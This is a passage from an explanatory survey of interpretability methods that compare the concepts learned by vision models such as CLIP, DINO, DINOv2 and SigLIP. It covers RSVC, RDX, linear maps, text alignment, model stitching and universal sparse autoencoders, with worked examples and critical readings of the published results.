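Dravid and colleagues could not get the method to work with diffusion models, a newer type of image generator. However, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) presents matched units for a diffusion model and a public version of CLIP, at four model sizes.

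### Predicting one model's concepts from another's activations

A concept need not have a unit of its own, so it makes sense to extract concepts first and compare those. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, do this with a method called RSVC. It works on one class of images at a time:

1. Collect the images that a model assigns to the class, such as barbells. Cut each into 16 small crops, enlarge the crops and run them through the model one by one. A Vision Transformer's activation for a crop is its summary token.
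2. Approximate the activations as $A_1\approx U_1W_1$. The ten rows of $W_1$ are concept directions, and each row of $U_1$ holds the strengths of the ten concepts in one crop. Strengths cannot be negative.
3. Do the same for the second model, then combine the two image sets and recompute both models' concept strengths on all of them.
4. Predict the first model's concept strengths from all of the second model's activations, $A_2$, by choosing the weights $V$ that minimise

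$$\frac1n\|A_2V-U_1\|_F^2+\lambda\|V\|_1 .$$

5. On new images, correlate each concept's predicted strengths with its true ones.

The term $\|V\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. As in Li and colleagues' regression, it penalises large weights and sets many to zero. Kondapaneni and colleagues use $\lambda=0.1$. The correlation in the last step is the concept's similarity score. Repeating the regression in the other direction tests whether the first model's activations predict the second model's concepts, and the results can differ between the two directions.

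Correlating the two sets of concept strengths directly would take less computation, but it makes models look more different than they are. One model's factorisation may put a dog's ears and snout into a single concept while the other's keeps them apart. If ears and snouts vary independently and by the same amount, the combined concept has a correlation of only 0.71 with each separate one. A regression from all the activations can add the two separate concepts together to predict the combined one well. In Kondapaneni and colleagues' experiments, the direct correlation was usually lower than the regression score.

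### A planted concept

There is no list of the concepts a real model lacks, so the group tested RSVC on a difference they had created. They trained two classifiers on photographs of birds, adding a small pink square at a random place in some of them. In the first classifier's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, a species of duck, so it helped identify them. In the second's, it appeared on half of all pictures regardless of species, so it didn't help tell species apart.

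RSVC extracted a pink-square concept from the first classifier. The concept's similarity score, computed from the second classifier's activations, was about 0. Two other concepts from the same class, the eider's black-and-white pattern and water, had high scores. So the low score was specific to the square, and the method found the planted difference. But a bright square that one model has learned to ignore is an easy case, and one planted concept isn't enough to estimate how often RSVC would miss a subtler one.

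Another experiment compared bird classifiers whose training differed to varying degrees. Changing only the random seed produced very similar concepts. Leaving out 169 classes of waterbirds made surprisingly little difference to the concepts, even though accuracy fell from 34% to 25%. Adding photographs of cars to the training set made each model's concepts harder to predict from the other's, and starting from a model trained on ImageNet had the largest effect. The scores therefore seem to reflect how much the training differed, although they changed little when a whole group of birds was left out.

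### Four pairs of real models

Kondapaneni and colleagues then compared four pairs of models: a small and a larger ResNet, a ResNet and a small Vision Transformer, a small and a large Vision Transformer, and DINO and a masked autoencoder. None of the pairs included CLIP. The models could usually predict each other's concepts fairly well, with many scores above 0.6. Every pair except DINO and the autoencoder also had several concepts that one model relied on and the other predicted poorly.

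For DINO and the autoencoder, the average score was 0.80 in both directions. The group had first trained both models further on bird photographs, which may have made them more alike. They also trained a second copy of DINO on the bird photographs with a different seed, and the two copies scored 0.89. Two models that began as the same DINO therefore fell 0.11 short of a perfect score, which is more than half of the 0.20 shortfall between DINO and the autoencoder. Some of that 0.11 may come from the regression rather than the models.

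An average can hide individual concepts that one model lacks. One DINO concept responded to the tail of a blue jay. The regression from the autoencoder's activations underestimated this concept on pictures of tails and overestimated it on pictures with no clear pattern. This suggests that the autoencoder's summary token contains no easily separated information about the tail.

Kondapaneni and colleagues examine these errors because the images that activate a concept most can be misleading. The regression minimises squared error, so the largest values influence the fit most. Two dissimilar concepts may then have the same top images but differ in how strongly they activate on all the others.

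Their main example is a ResNet-50 concept, found in the barbell class, that responds to hands lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept from the activations of a small Vision Transformer were too low for pictures with hands, people and squat racks, and too high for close-ups of weight plates. They conclude that the Transformer doesn't represent hands lifting a barbell. A more cautious reading is that a sparse linear regression couldn't find the concept in the summary tokens of the Transformer's last layer.

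### Does a poorly predicted concept matter?

A low score could come from errors on images where the concept makes no difference to the model's answer. Kondapaneni and colleagues check this with a replacement test. They replace one column of the first model's concept strengths $U_1$ with the strengths predicted from the second model, multiply the result by $W_1$ to get activations, and pass these to the first model's classifier. As a baseline, they do the same with strengths predicted from the first model's own activations.

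For example, suppose an image has strength 3 for "hands lifting a barbell" and 2 for "gym floor", and the classifier outputs "barbell" if the first number is larger. Replacing the 3 with a prediction of 2.8 from the model's own activations leaves the output the same, but replacing it with a prediction of 1 from the other model's activations changes the output.

In the experiments, the activations moved further from the baseline as the similarity score dropped. The classifier's probabilities also changed, but only for concepts that mattered to its decisions. Even a poor prediction of an unimportant concept left them unchanged. The score therefore reflects differences that can change a model's behaviour, if one also considers the concept's importance.

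For DINO and the autoencoder, small drops in the score accompanied relatively large changes in the classifier's output. The researchers could not tell whether this came from how the models had learned or from the bird dataset.

### A decodable concept may have no matching unit

A high RSVC score means that one model's concept is linearly decodable from the other model, so some weighted sum of the other model's units follows the concept's strength. This is a much weaker result than finding a single matching unit. If a DINO concept's strength equalled the sum of 100 independent CLIP units with the same variance, it would have a correlation of only 0.1 with each unit, but a regression on all 100 could predict it perfectly.

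Kondapaneni and colleagues used a small ResNet to predict a larger one's concept for volleyball players in action. The regression approximated the concept by combining the small network's separate units for balls in the air, athletes in gyms and close-ups of nets.

Being able to decode a concept from a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. CLIP might never compute the weighted sum that the regression found. The replacement test can't settle this, because it feeds the predicted strengths back into the model the concept came from, not into CLIP.

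The penalty on the weights makes RSVC stricter, but it also makes the result depend on the coordinates. For independent units with variance 1, the formula gives a unit whose correlation with the concept is $r_j>0$ the weight

$$v_j=\max\left(r_j-\frac{\lambda}{2},\,0\right).$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, any unit with a correlation below 0.05 gets a weight of zero. A concept that has its own unit has a correlation of 1 with it, so that unit keeps a nonzero weight. If the activations are rotated so that the concept is spread evenly over 500 units, each unit's correlation with the concept is only $1/\sqrt{500}\approx0.045$. All the weights then become zero and the regression misses the concept, even though the rotation has destroyed no information.

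Units in real models are not independent, so the effect will rarely be this extreme. But CLIP's loss does not determine this kind of rotation, so a low score for CLIP could mean that a concept is spread thinly over many units. A regression with a smaller penalty would help to check this.

### Looking for disagreement directly

Methods that extract concepts from each model separately can miss small differences. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) demonstrated this with a small network trained to recognise the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8, comparing a training stage with 94% accuracy to a later one with 98%. Factorising each stage's activations into three concepts gave practically the same top images for both. The stages differed on unusual digits, whose concept strengths were too small for them to appear among the top images.

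Their alternative, RDX, looks for images that one model places close together and the other doesn't. For each image $i$, it ranks all the other images by distance. If $D_A(i,j)$ is the rank of image $j$ in model A, with 1 for the nearest, the disagreement between the models is

$$G(i,j)=\tanh\left(\gamma\,\frac{D_A(i,j)-D_B(i,j)}{\min\big(D_A(i,j),\,D_B(i,j)\big)}\right).$$

The value is negative when the two images are closer in A. Dividing by the smaller rank gives close neighbours more weight. A pair with rank 1 in A and 101 in B gives $-100$ inside the bracket before multiplying by $\gamma$, while a pair with ranks 500 and 600 gives $-0.2$. The tanh function then keeps the result between −1 and 1. RDX clusters images whose pairwise values are strongly negative and presents a small set from each cluster as a concept specific to A.

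Kondapaneni and colleagues measured success by how often two images in such a set were closer in A than in B. RDX did better than sparse autoencoders and other concept-extraction methods, which isn't surprising, since it selects images by almost the same criterion. Its results on known differences are more convincing. In one test, the group trained one network to give upside-down digits their usual labels and another to give them new labels. RDX picked out sets in which only the first network mixed upright and upside-down digits, while the sets from two older methods had no clear connection to the difference.

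The RDX paper also compared released models, pairing DINO with DINOv2, and CLIP with a CLIP trained further on wildlife photographs. It did not compare CLIP with DINO. On photographs of three kinds of primate, DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and for gibbons with white fur on the chin. Several of DINO's groups seemed to be based on the setting, such as animals behind a fence. But linear classifiers trained on the two models told the three kinds apart almost equally well (92.1% for DINOv2, 91.8% for DINO), so DINO may contain much of the same information, arranged differently.

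RDX can partly separate these cases by first applying a linear map to one model's activations, chosen to maximize their CKA with the other model's. When the two CLIP models were compared on maple trees, one cluster of trees in autumn colours disappeared after this step. Both models could represent autumn foliage and differed only in how much weight they gave it. Differences that remain after alignment are more likely to be real differences in content, although which ones remain might vary between equally good alignments.

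RDX defines a concept as a small set of images, so a property that varies by degrees, such as roundness, has to appear as several separate sets. The method also needs the distance between every pair of images, and the group used it on at most about 5,000 images.

### Concepts as clusters of patches

*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) covers CLIP, DINO, a masked autoencoder and a supervised classifier, all Vision Transformers of the same size. The researchers used a quarter of ImageNet's training images and averaged activations over a block of neighbouring patches to get one activation per image. They then compressed the activations to fewer dimensions and ran a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions. Each cluster is a concept, which can have any shape and need not lie along a direction.

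Vielhaben and colleagues compare two models by how often they agree on whether two patches belong in the same cluster. If model A groups four patches as $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, and model B groups them as $\{1,2,3\}$ and $\{4\}$, the models agree on three of the six pairs and score 0.5. The paper uses a version of this score that allows patches to belong partly to a cluster. Applying the same idea to one cluster from each model gives a distance between two concepts.

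DINO and the autoencoder were more similar to each other than either was to CLIP or the supervised classifier. Every pair of models was more similar in early layers than in late ones, which suggests that their early layers learn similar basic features and their later layers specialise. In a late layer, CLIP, DINO and the autoencoder kept concepts for dogs close together, while the supervised classifier's concepts were less organised by meaning.

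The published comparison of CLIP and DINO, though, gives only one score for each pair of layers. Vielhaben and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to pair individual concepts only for the sixth layers of DINO and the autoencoder. Close pairs included blurriness and zebra stripes, and distant ones included a vertical texture and a pattern resembling a fountain or fog. CLIP was also trained on different images from the other three models, so captions may not explain its lower similarity to DINO.

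The clustering also adds uncertainty. Two runs on the same late layer had an agreement score of only about 0.84 for most models, and the algorithm excluded many patches as noise. The score isn't corrected for chance agreement, which is high because most pairs of patches lie in different clusters in both models. For example, two unrelated groupings into 100 equal clusters would agree on 98% of pairs.

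One would expect a layer to be most similar to one of its neighbours, so Vielhaben and colleagues tested their definition of a concept by checking how often this held. For patch activations, clusters did better than principal components in CLIP (100% of layers against 90%) but worse in DINO (90% against 100%), which gives no clear reason to replace directions with clusters.

### The images and the factorisation affect the answer

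Two concepts can match on one set of images and not on another. For example, DINO might have a concept that is active whenever an image contains a dog, and CLIP might have one that is active whenever an image contains grass.

| Number of images | Dog and grass | Dog only | Grass only | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from parks | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Balanced set | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

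On the park photographs, the two concepts look like a moderately good match. Cutting the images into crops helps separate them, because many crops contain the dog without the grass or the reverse. In the pink-square experiment, every test picture of an eider had the square, and only the crops could distinguish the square from the bird. Crops can't separate things that appear in the same place. Vielhaben and colleagues note that if only dogs have a certain colour in the dataset, a concept for the colour will look like a concept for dogs.

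The number of concepts extracted also affects how many appear to be missing from one model. When Kondapaneni and colleagues extracted 20 concepts per class with RSVC instead of 10, the factorisation captured more of the activations, but the number of poorly predicted concepts rose disproportionately. A claim such as "DINO has 30 concepts that CLIP lacks" can therefore only be interpreted alongside the number of concepts extracted. Extracting too few misses real differences in the part of the activations that the factorisation leaves out. When more are extracted, the additional concepts may be finer distinctions that only one model makes or artefacts of the factorisation.

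To see how much the factorisation contributes to the prediction error, the group also predicted each model's concepts from its own activations. These predictions were also imperfect, partly because concept strengths cannot be negative and so are not an exact linear function of the activations. They were still clearly better than predictions from another model's activations. The gap between the two scores is a better sign of a missing concept than the cross-model score alone. If DINO's own activations predict one of its concepts with a score of 0.7 and CLIP's predict it with a score of 0.65, there is little reason to think that CLIP lacks the concept.

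This baseline doesn't account for factorisations that give different results when repeated, which is a particular problem with sparse autoencoders. In the experiment with 3s, 5s and 8s, the sparse autoencoder's concepts were less mixed for the weaker stage of the network than for the stronger one, so relying on them would have led someone to conclude that the worse model was better.

RSVC also produces a separate set of concepts for every class. Over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that makes 10,000 concepts per model, and comparing two ResNets took about 20 hours on one graphics card. Stripes can appear among both the zebra and the tiger concepts, with a separate regression and score each time, so the same pattern could count as shared for one class and missing for the other.

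## Can a linear map carry concepts from CLIP to DINO?

Kondapaneni and colleagues predicted one concept at a time, so they first needed a list of concepts. Researchers can fit a linear map between two whole activation spaces without such a list. Once they fit it on enough images, they can use it to translate any direction from one model to the other, including directions for concepts that nobody has extracted yet.

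### Two ways to fit a map

Let $x_i$ be CLIP's activation for image $i$ and $y_i$ be DINO's. The least-squares map consists of the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|Wx_i+b-y_i\|^2 .$$

If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the activations after subtracting their means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, the solution is

$$W=YX^\top(XX^\top)^{-1},\qquad b=\bar y-W\bar x .$$

The Procrustes map, which Gupta and colleagues used to align CLIP models, can only rotate and reflect. The singular value decomposition $YX^\top=U\Sigma V^\top$ splits $YX^\top$ into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection. Leaving out the stretch $\Sigma$ gives the best-fitting map, $\hat Q=UV^\top$.

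The fitted map also translates concepts. If DINO represents a concept along the direction $v$, then replacing $y$ with its prediction gives

$$y\cdot v\approx(Wx+b)\cdot v=x\cdot(W^\top v)+b\cdot v ,$$

so the matching direction in CLIP is $W^\top v$.

Suppose the two models give four images these activations:

| Image | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Car | $(2,0)$ | $(0,4)$ |
| Cake | $(-2,0)$ | $(0,-4)$ |
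| Mug, handle on the left | $(0,1)$ | $(-1,0)$ |
| Mug, handle on the right | $(0,-1)$ | $(1,0)$ |

The means are zero, and the formulas give

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\16&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The least-squares map reproduces DINO's activations exactly. The Procrustes map puts the car at $(0,2)$ instead of $(0,4)$, and its $R^2$ is $1-8/34=0.76$, although every predicted vector points in the right direction.

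Least squares is the more natural choice for CLIP and DINO, since DINO's loss only partly determines how its activations are stretched. But a map from 512 to 768 entries has 393,984 parameters, so a good fit is weak evidence until someone checks the map on new images.

### A good fit can lose a whole concept

Now suppose that CLIP gives both mugs the activation $(0,0)$. The best map from CLIP to DINO predicts the car and the cake exactly, but predicts $(0,0)$ for both mugs. The squared error is 2 out of 34, so $R^2$ is 0.94, even though the map has lost all information about the handle. The best map from DINO to CLIP fits perfectly.

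A high $R^2$ on new images shows that a linear map predicts the directions in which the target model's activations vary most. These directions may separate only broad categories, such as vehicles and food. Testing whether a finer distinction survives requires measuring the fit along that concept's own direction, both from CLIP to DINO and from DINO to CLIP. A low $R^2$ doesn't prove that the source model lacks the information, because the relationship may be nonlinear.

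### Naming an image model's features with text

A map into CLIP's space lets users search an image-only model with words, because CLIP's text encoder places captions in the same space. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) fitted least-squares maps from many image models, including DINO, to a mid-sized CLIP, using only ImageNet's training images without the labels. To search for "red food", they put the phrase into several templates such as "a photo of the large …", averaged CLIP's embeddings of the results, and looked for images whose mapped activations had high cosine similarity with this average.

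The $R^2$ on ImageNet's test images was above 0.6 for many pairs of models. That leaves up to 40% of the variance unexplained, so zero-shot classification is a more informative test. Zero-shot classification assigns each image to the class whose name has the most similar text embedding, without labelled examples. On a task with 17 broad categories of animals, self-supervised Vision Transformers reached 85% accuracy, compared with about 6% for random guessing. This is good evidence that such models separate broad categories along directions that a linear map can carry to CLIP.

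The maps did much worse on digits, where most models scored only slightly above chance. This doesn't show that DINO can't represent digits, because CLIP also did poorly on them and a map can learn little about digits from ImageNet photographs. Most of the models beat CLIP at naming colours, but that test had only eleven images, each a single block of colour.

Moayeri and colleagues also fitted maps directly to classify ImageNet images, using the text embeddings of the class names. Averaged over four models, these maps were 5% better than the least-squares maps on tasks related to ImageNet and 11% worse on unrelated ones. A map fitted to labels can discard information that doesn't help predict them, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how much of the space it preserves.

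Maps from CLIP to the other models preserved less of the target models' classification accuracy. The researchers attribute this to CLIP's embedding having relatively few entries. CLIP may also have discarded details that the other models use, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

They also translated features into words. They took the vector that a DINO classifier uses to recognise each ImageNet class, mapped it to CLIP, and had a language model produce one word for it. People judged 92% of the words relevant to pictures of the class, but only 60% described the main object. For example, the vector for "fiddler crab" gave "crab", "water tower" gave "freeway", and "American alligator" gave "Florida". The map apparently carried the general subject more reliably than the exact class, although some errors may come from the language model.

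The method is still in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) fits the same kind of map to describe in words which features led to a classifier's decision.

### Attaching language to DINOv2 and DINOv3

More recent methods connect text to DINO's patch activations, so they can outline objects by name. Researchers call this open-vocabulary segmentation because the user can choose any category names. They usually score it by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each category, they divide the area where the prediction and the correct outline overlap by the area that either covers, then average the results over all categories.

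Barsellotti, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Talking to DINO*, map CLIP's text embeddings into DINOv2's space. Their method, Talk2DINO, keeps both models frozen and trains only a small network,

$$\psi(t)=W_b^\top\tanh(W_a^\top t+b_a)+b_b ,$$

on about 80,000 captioned photographs. A caption usually describes only part of a picture, so the method first uses DINOv2's attention maps, which highlight different regions, to compute several weighted averages of the patches. A contrastive loss then pulls the mapped caption towards the average that matches it best. To segment a new image, Talk2DINO gives each patch the category whose mapped name is most similar to it.

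With a mid-sized DINOv2, Talk2DINO scored 21.1 on ADE20K, a set of varied scenes with 150 categories, and 36.6 on Cityscapes, which has 19 street categories. A linear map scored 20.1 and 35.6. The nonlinearity adds only one point on each, which suggests that the two models' directions for these categories correspond roughly linearly. This is weaker evidence than a good least-squares fit would be, because the correct category only has to score higher than the others.

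Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024), in *DINOv2 Meets Text*, don't use CLIP's text encoder at all. Their method, dino.txt, trains a new text encoder to match a frozen DINOv2, using a pool of 2.3 billion image-caption pairs. It also trains two extra transformer layers on top of DINOv2. The loss compares each caption with DINOv2's summary token joined to the average of its patch tokens, so it affects both. Siméoni and colleagues applied the same method to DINOv3 and compared models of equal size:

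| Model | ImageNet, zero-shot (%) | Finding the image for a caption (%) | ADE20K (mIoU) | Cityscapes (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6 | 37.1 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 83.1 | 55.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 |
| DINOv2 with dino.txt | 81.6 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| DINOv3 with dino.txt | 82.3 | 45.6 | 24.7 | 36.9 |

DINOv3 is almost as good as SigLIP 2 at naming the main object and much better at outlining objects, but about 10 points worse at finding the image that matches a caption. CLIP's loss doesn't train its patch outputs directly, and its low segmentation scores partly reflect how the researchers read out those patches. Barsellotti and colleagues list a method that changes the attention in a frozen CLIP of the same size and reaches 17.3 on ADE20K and 31.4 on Cityscapes. Much of the apparent gap therefore doesn't come from missing concepts.

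Newer methods mostly change the map or the system around it. *dinov3.seg* (2026) adds further trained components to the text-aligned DINOv3. Yoon, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *DINOde*, map CLIP's text embeddings to DINOv3 and argue that doing this in one step can distort relations such as the closeness of "cat" and "dog". Their method starts with a linear map and then moves the embedding $z$ in small steps of size $\Delta t$:

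$$z\leftarrow\frac{z+\Delta t\,\tilde v}{\|z+\Delta t\,\tilde v\|},\qquad \tilde v=v-(v\cdot z)\,z .$$

A trained network outputs the direction $v$ at each step. Subtracting $(v\cdot z)\,z$ from $v$ leaves only movement along the unit sphere. Yoon and colleagues report better segmentation than earlier methods, though they also call a single-step network a surprisingly strong baseline.

### Does the text reveal DINO's concepts or impose CLIP's?

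A linear map takes each phrase to one direction in DINO's space. A flexible enough map could create such directions even if DINO had learned nothing like the concept. But Talk2DINO's map also works on images from other collections, so it can't simply have memorised a target for each phrase.

Barsellotti and colleagues provide a better control by training the same small network with other image encoders. On ADE20K, mid-sized models scored 21.1 with DINOv2, 4.5 with the original DINO, 3.8 with CLIP and 1.1 with a masked autoencoder. The network alone therefore can't produce DINOv2's score, and DINOv2's patches must already separate many of the categories. A low score is harder to interpret, because CLIP clearly represents many of these objects but its patches don't localise them well. The method also depends on DINOv2's attention maps highlighting coherent regions.

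The dino.txt experiments show that text can be matched to DINOv2 without concepts from CLIP. A new text encoder matched to the frozen DINOv2 reached 79.8% accuracy on ImageNet without the two extra layers. Adding the layers left this almost unchanged (79.7%) but raised accuracy at matching captions and images from 35.1% to 42.1%. Object names are apparently easy to read from DINOv2's output, while other caption content needs more processing. The extra layers receive only that output, so they can combine information in it but can't recover what DINOv2 discarded.

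*TDDN* (2026) connects DINOv3 to RoBERTa, a language model trained on text alone, again with both models frozen. But it trains about 80 million parameters between them, so it is weaker evidence that the two spaces already correspond. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) reports that the two largest DINOv3 models are comparable to a mid-sized CLIP on tests of word meaning, such as whether a noun's nearest neighbours belong to the same category. This also suggests that DINOv3 can learn some of the structure of meaning without captions.

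A text search can only find concepts that the text describes, though. Fel and colleagues' "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active everywhere except on an animal, would be hard to find this way because captions have no ordinary phrase for them. The names are also approximate. When Jose and colleagues tested dino.txt on ADE20K with perfect outlines, it scored only 38.9, so most of the remaining errors came from naming. In one bathroom photograph, it labelled a wall as "shower". Replacing the category names with the words closest to the image activations raised the score by up to 2.1 points. A wrong label can therefore mean that the category name poorly describes what DINOv2 represents.

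### Comparing images with shared anchors

Two models can also be compared without fitting any map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose $K$ anchor images and describe every other image by its similarity to them. If the anchors have activations $a_1,\dots,a_K$ in a model, an image with activation $x$ becomes

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(x,a_1),\,\dots,\,\cos(x,a_K)\big).$$

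Both models use the same anchor images, so the third entry of a relative representation is the image's similarity to the third anchor in either model. If the two models' relative representations agree, a dog classifier trained on DINO's could run on CLIP's without changes.

If the anchors are the car, the cake and the mug with its handle on the left from the first table, the other mug becomes $(0,0,-1)$ in both models, even though its activation is $(0,-1)$ in CLIP and $(1,0)$ in DINO. With only the car and the cake as anchors, both mugs become $(0,0)$, so they can't be told apart. In general, the anchors must span all the directions of the activations to preserve everything except length. For activations with 768 entries, this takes at least 768 anchors.

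Like any cosines, these change when a model's activations are stretched, so two models can have different relative representations even if a linear map connects them exactly. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) revises both the anchors and the measure of similarity. A whitened inner product $x^\top C^{-1}a$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, is unaffected by any invertible linear map $A$:

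$$(Ax)^\top(ACA^\top)^{-1}(Aa)=x^\top C^{-1}a .$$

The disadvantage is that whitening gives directions with very little variance, which may be mostly noise, as much weight as the main ones.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists successful transfers between models with different random seeds or architectures, and across languages and datasets. Those results don't establish that the method works between CLIP and DINO, because the two models have different training objectives, which may produce different similarities between the same images.

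### Can one model's later layers use the other's activations?

Model stitching tests a map by whether the second model can use its output. The early layers $R$ of a source model process the image, a small trained stitch layer $S$ translates the activations, and the later layers $T$ of a target model finish the computation:

$$F(x)=T\big(S(R(x))\big).$$

Only $S$ changes during training. This can reveal errors that don't show up in $R^2$. If DINO's later layers use which side of a mug the handle is on, the map with an $R^2$ of 0.94 would not give them that information.

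Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, stitched large versions of CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, mostly with a small two-layer network as the stitch layer. When they trained this layer to match the target model's activations at the point of connection, the errors there were very small, but the later layers often amplified them, especially when the connection was early. Training the stitch layer to match the target's final activations worked better. For stitches from DINOv2 to SigLIP 2, it raised linear probe accuracy on satellite photographs at all six positions tested, for example from 45.3% to 55.7% at layer 18 of 24.

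Mai and colleagues then trained the stitch layer further on the labels of the satellite photographs. This makes the accuracy harder to interpret, because the layer can learn the task in addition to translating between the models. As a control, they inserted the same kind of layer into a single model and trained it the same way.

| Accuracy (%) by stitch position | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
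|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into itself | 41.5 | 59.7 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| CLIP into itself | 48.5 | 63.1 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| CLIP into DINOv2 | 53.1 | 65.8 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| DINOv2 into CLIP | 54.1 | 68.1 | 72.0 | 71.9 |

An ordinary linear probe on DINOv2 scored 46.7%. Inserting a trained layer at layer 22, with no second model, raised that by 23 points. Stitching DINOv2 into CLIP added only 2 points over this control, or about 32 of the 1,612 test images. Stitching did beat the control at every position in the table.

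CLIP's activations work less well in DINOv2's late layers. The combination beats both controls at layers 6 and 14, but at layers 18 and 22 it scores 5 to 6 points below DINOv2 stitched into itself. Mai and colleagues suggest that CLIP discards information that DINOv2's layers can't recover. If so, CLIP seems to lose this information mainly in its later layers. Alternatively, DINOv2 may have too few layers left to process unfamiliar input.

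A linear stitch layer performed nearly as well as the two-layer network late in the models. At layer 22, it scored 69.6% compared with the network's 71.8% from DINOv2 to SigLIP 2, and 71.9% compared with 72.2% in the other direction. At layer 2, the linear layer scored 26.1% from DINOv2 to SigLIP 2, while the two-layer network scored 51.7%. The relationship between the models' activations therefore seems closer to linear in late layers than in early ones, at least for this pair.

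These accuracies depend on training with the labels of one task. In a stricter test, Mai and colleagues fitted the stitch layer at layer 22 on 1.1 million general images without labels, then trained only a linear classifier for the satellite photographs. From DINOv2 to SigLIP 2, accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 54.7% when they fitted the stitch layer on satellite images, so the translation isn't specific to one kind of image. But SigLIP 2's training includes DINO-style self-distillation, so this pair is probably easier to connect than DINOv2 and the original CLIP, for which they don't report the same test.

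## Can several models be described with one dictionary of concepts?

A linear map can convert any direction in CLIP to one in DINO, but it doesn't list the concepts the two models share. Post-hoc matching produces such a list from concepts extracted from each model separately, but two extractions can give different concepts even for the same model. Thasarathan and colleagues avoid matching by training one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on several models at once. Each latent in their universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) has the same number in every model. Latent 3152, for instance, responds to yellow in all three models they studied, so someone who has worked out its meaning in DINOv2 can look it up in SigLIP.

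A USAE also scales better than pairwise comparison. Ten models require 45 pairwise comparisons, whereas a USAE for ten models has ten encoders and ten dictionaries.

### One code, several dictionaries

Each model needs its own encoder and its own dictionary, because the models' activations have different coordinates and may have different numbers of entries. The models share only the sparse code in between. Training repeats five steps:

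1. Pick one of the $M$ models at random. Call it model $i$.
2. Encode its activations for a batch of images with model $i$'s own TopK encoder, which gives a code $z$ for each activation.
3. Decode this one code with every model's dictionary, which gives a reconstruction $\hat a^{(j)}=zD^{(j)}$ for each model $j$.
4. Add up the reconstruction errors. With the batch's activations in the rows of $A^{(j)}$ and the codes in the rows of $Z$, the loss is
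$$L_{\text{universal}}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\|A^{(j)}-ZD^{(j)}\|_F .$$
5. Update the encoder and dictionary of model $i$, and leave the others as they are.

For $M$ models, the training procedure of Thasarathan and colleagues takes $M$ reconstructions per step. Encoding every model in every step would take $M^2$ reconstructions, which needs a lot of memory. Encoding one model and reconstructing one would take a single reconstruction, but they found that training then converged slowly.

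Here is one step with two models, two latents and $K=1$. The first latent stands for stripes and the second for grass.

| | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary vector for stripes | $(1,0)$ | $(0,0,2)$ |
| Dictionary vector for grass | $(0,1)$ | $(1,0,0)$ |
| Activation for a patch of zebra | $(3,1)$ | $(0.5,\,0,\,5)$ |

Suppose training randomly selects DINOv2, and its encoder produces the code $(3,0)$. DINOv2's dictionary turns this into $(3,0)$, with an error of length 1. SigLIP's dictionary turns it into $(0,0,6)$, with an error of length 1.12, so the loss is 2.12. If the encoder had produced $(2.5,0)$, the errors would have been 1.12 for DINOv2 and 0.5 for SigLIP, for a loss of 1.62. The update therefore pushes the encoder towards a code that describes DINOv2 slightly less well and SigLIP much better.

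DINOv2's dictionary affects only DINOv2's reconstruction, so in this step it learns to decode DINOv2's own code. SigLIP's dictionary doesn't change. Only the encoders are therefore trained to produce codes that the other models' dictionaries can use. This follows from the published pseudocode, provided that the program discards the gradients of the models it doesn't update.

### The loss favours shared concepts

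Only $K$ latents can be active for a patch, so concepts compete for places. Suppose that DINOv2's encoder has one place left, and that two latents would reduce the errors by these amounts:

| Latent | DINOv2 | SigLIP | Classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Converging lines | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the dictionary had room for only one more concept, an SAE trained on DINOv2 alone would learn converging lines. A USAE would learn fur instead, even though converging lines are more important for representing images in DINOv2. Thasarathan and colleagues say that universal training selects concepts that all the models represent well.

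The update rule probably strengthens this preference. If SigLIP's encoder never activates the latent for converging lines, training never adjusts SigLIP's dictionary vector for that latent, so the vector keeps its arbitrary initial value. Each time DINOv2's encoder activates the latent, SigLIP's reconstruction includes this arbitrary vector and usually gets worse. Training therefore pushes DINOv2's encoder away from latents that SigLIP doesn't use. Nobody has measured how large the effect is.

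A USAE can therefore show that models share concepts, but the fraction of its latents common to all models overstates how much the models have in common.

### Three models, 6,144 latents

The experiment covered DINOv2, SigLIP and a Vision Transformer trained to classify ImageNet images, which the paper calls ViT. Thasarathan and colleagues trained the USAE on the models' last-layer activations for ImageNet's training images and evaluated it on the validation images. Training took about three days on one graphics card. The dictionary had 6,144 latents, eight times the number of entries in the largest activation vector (768).

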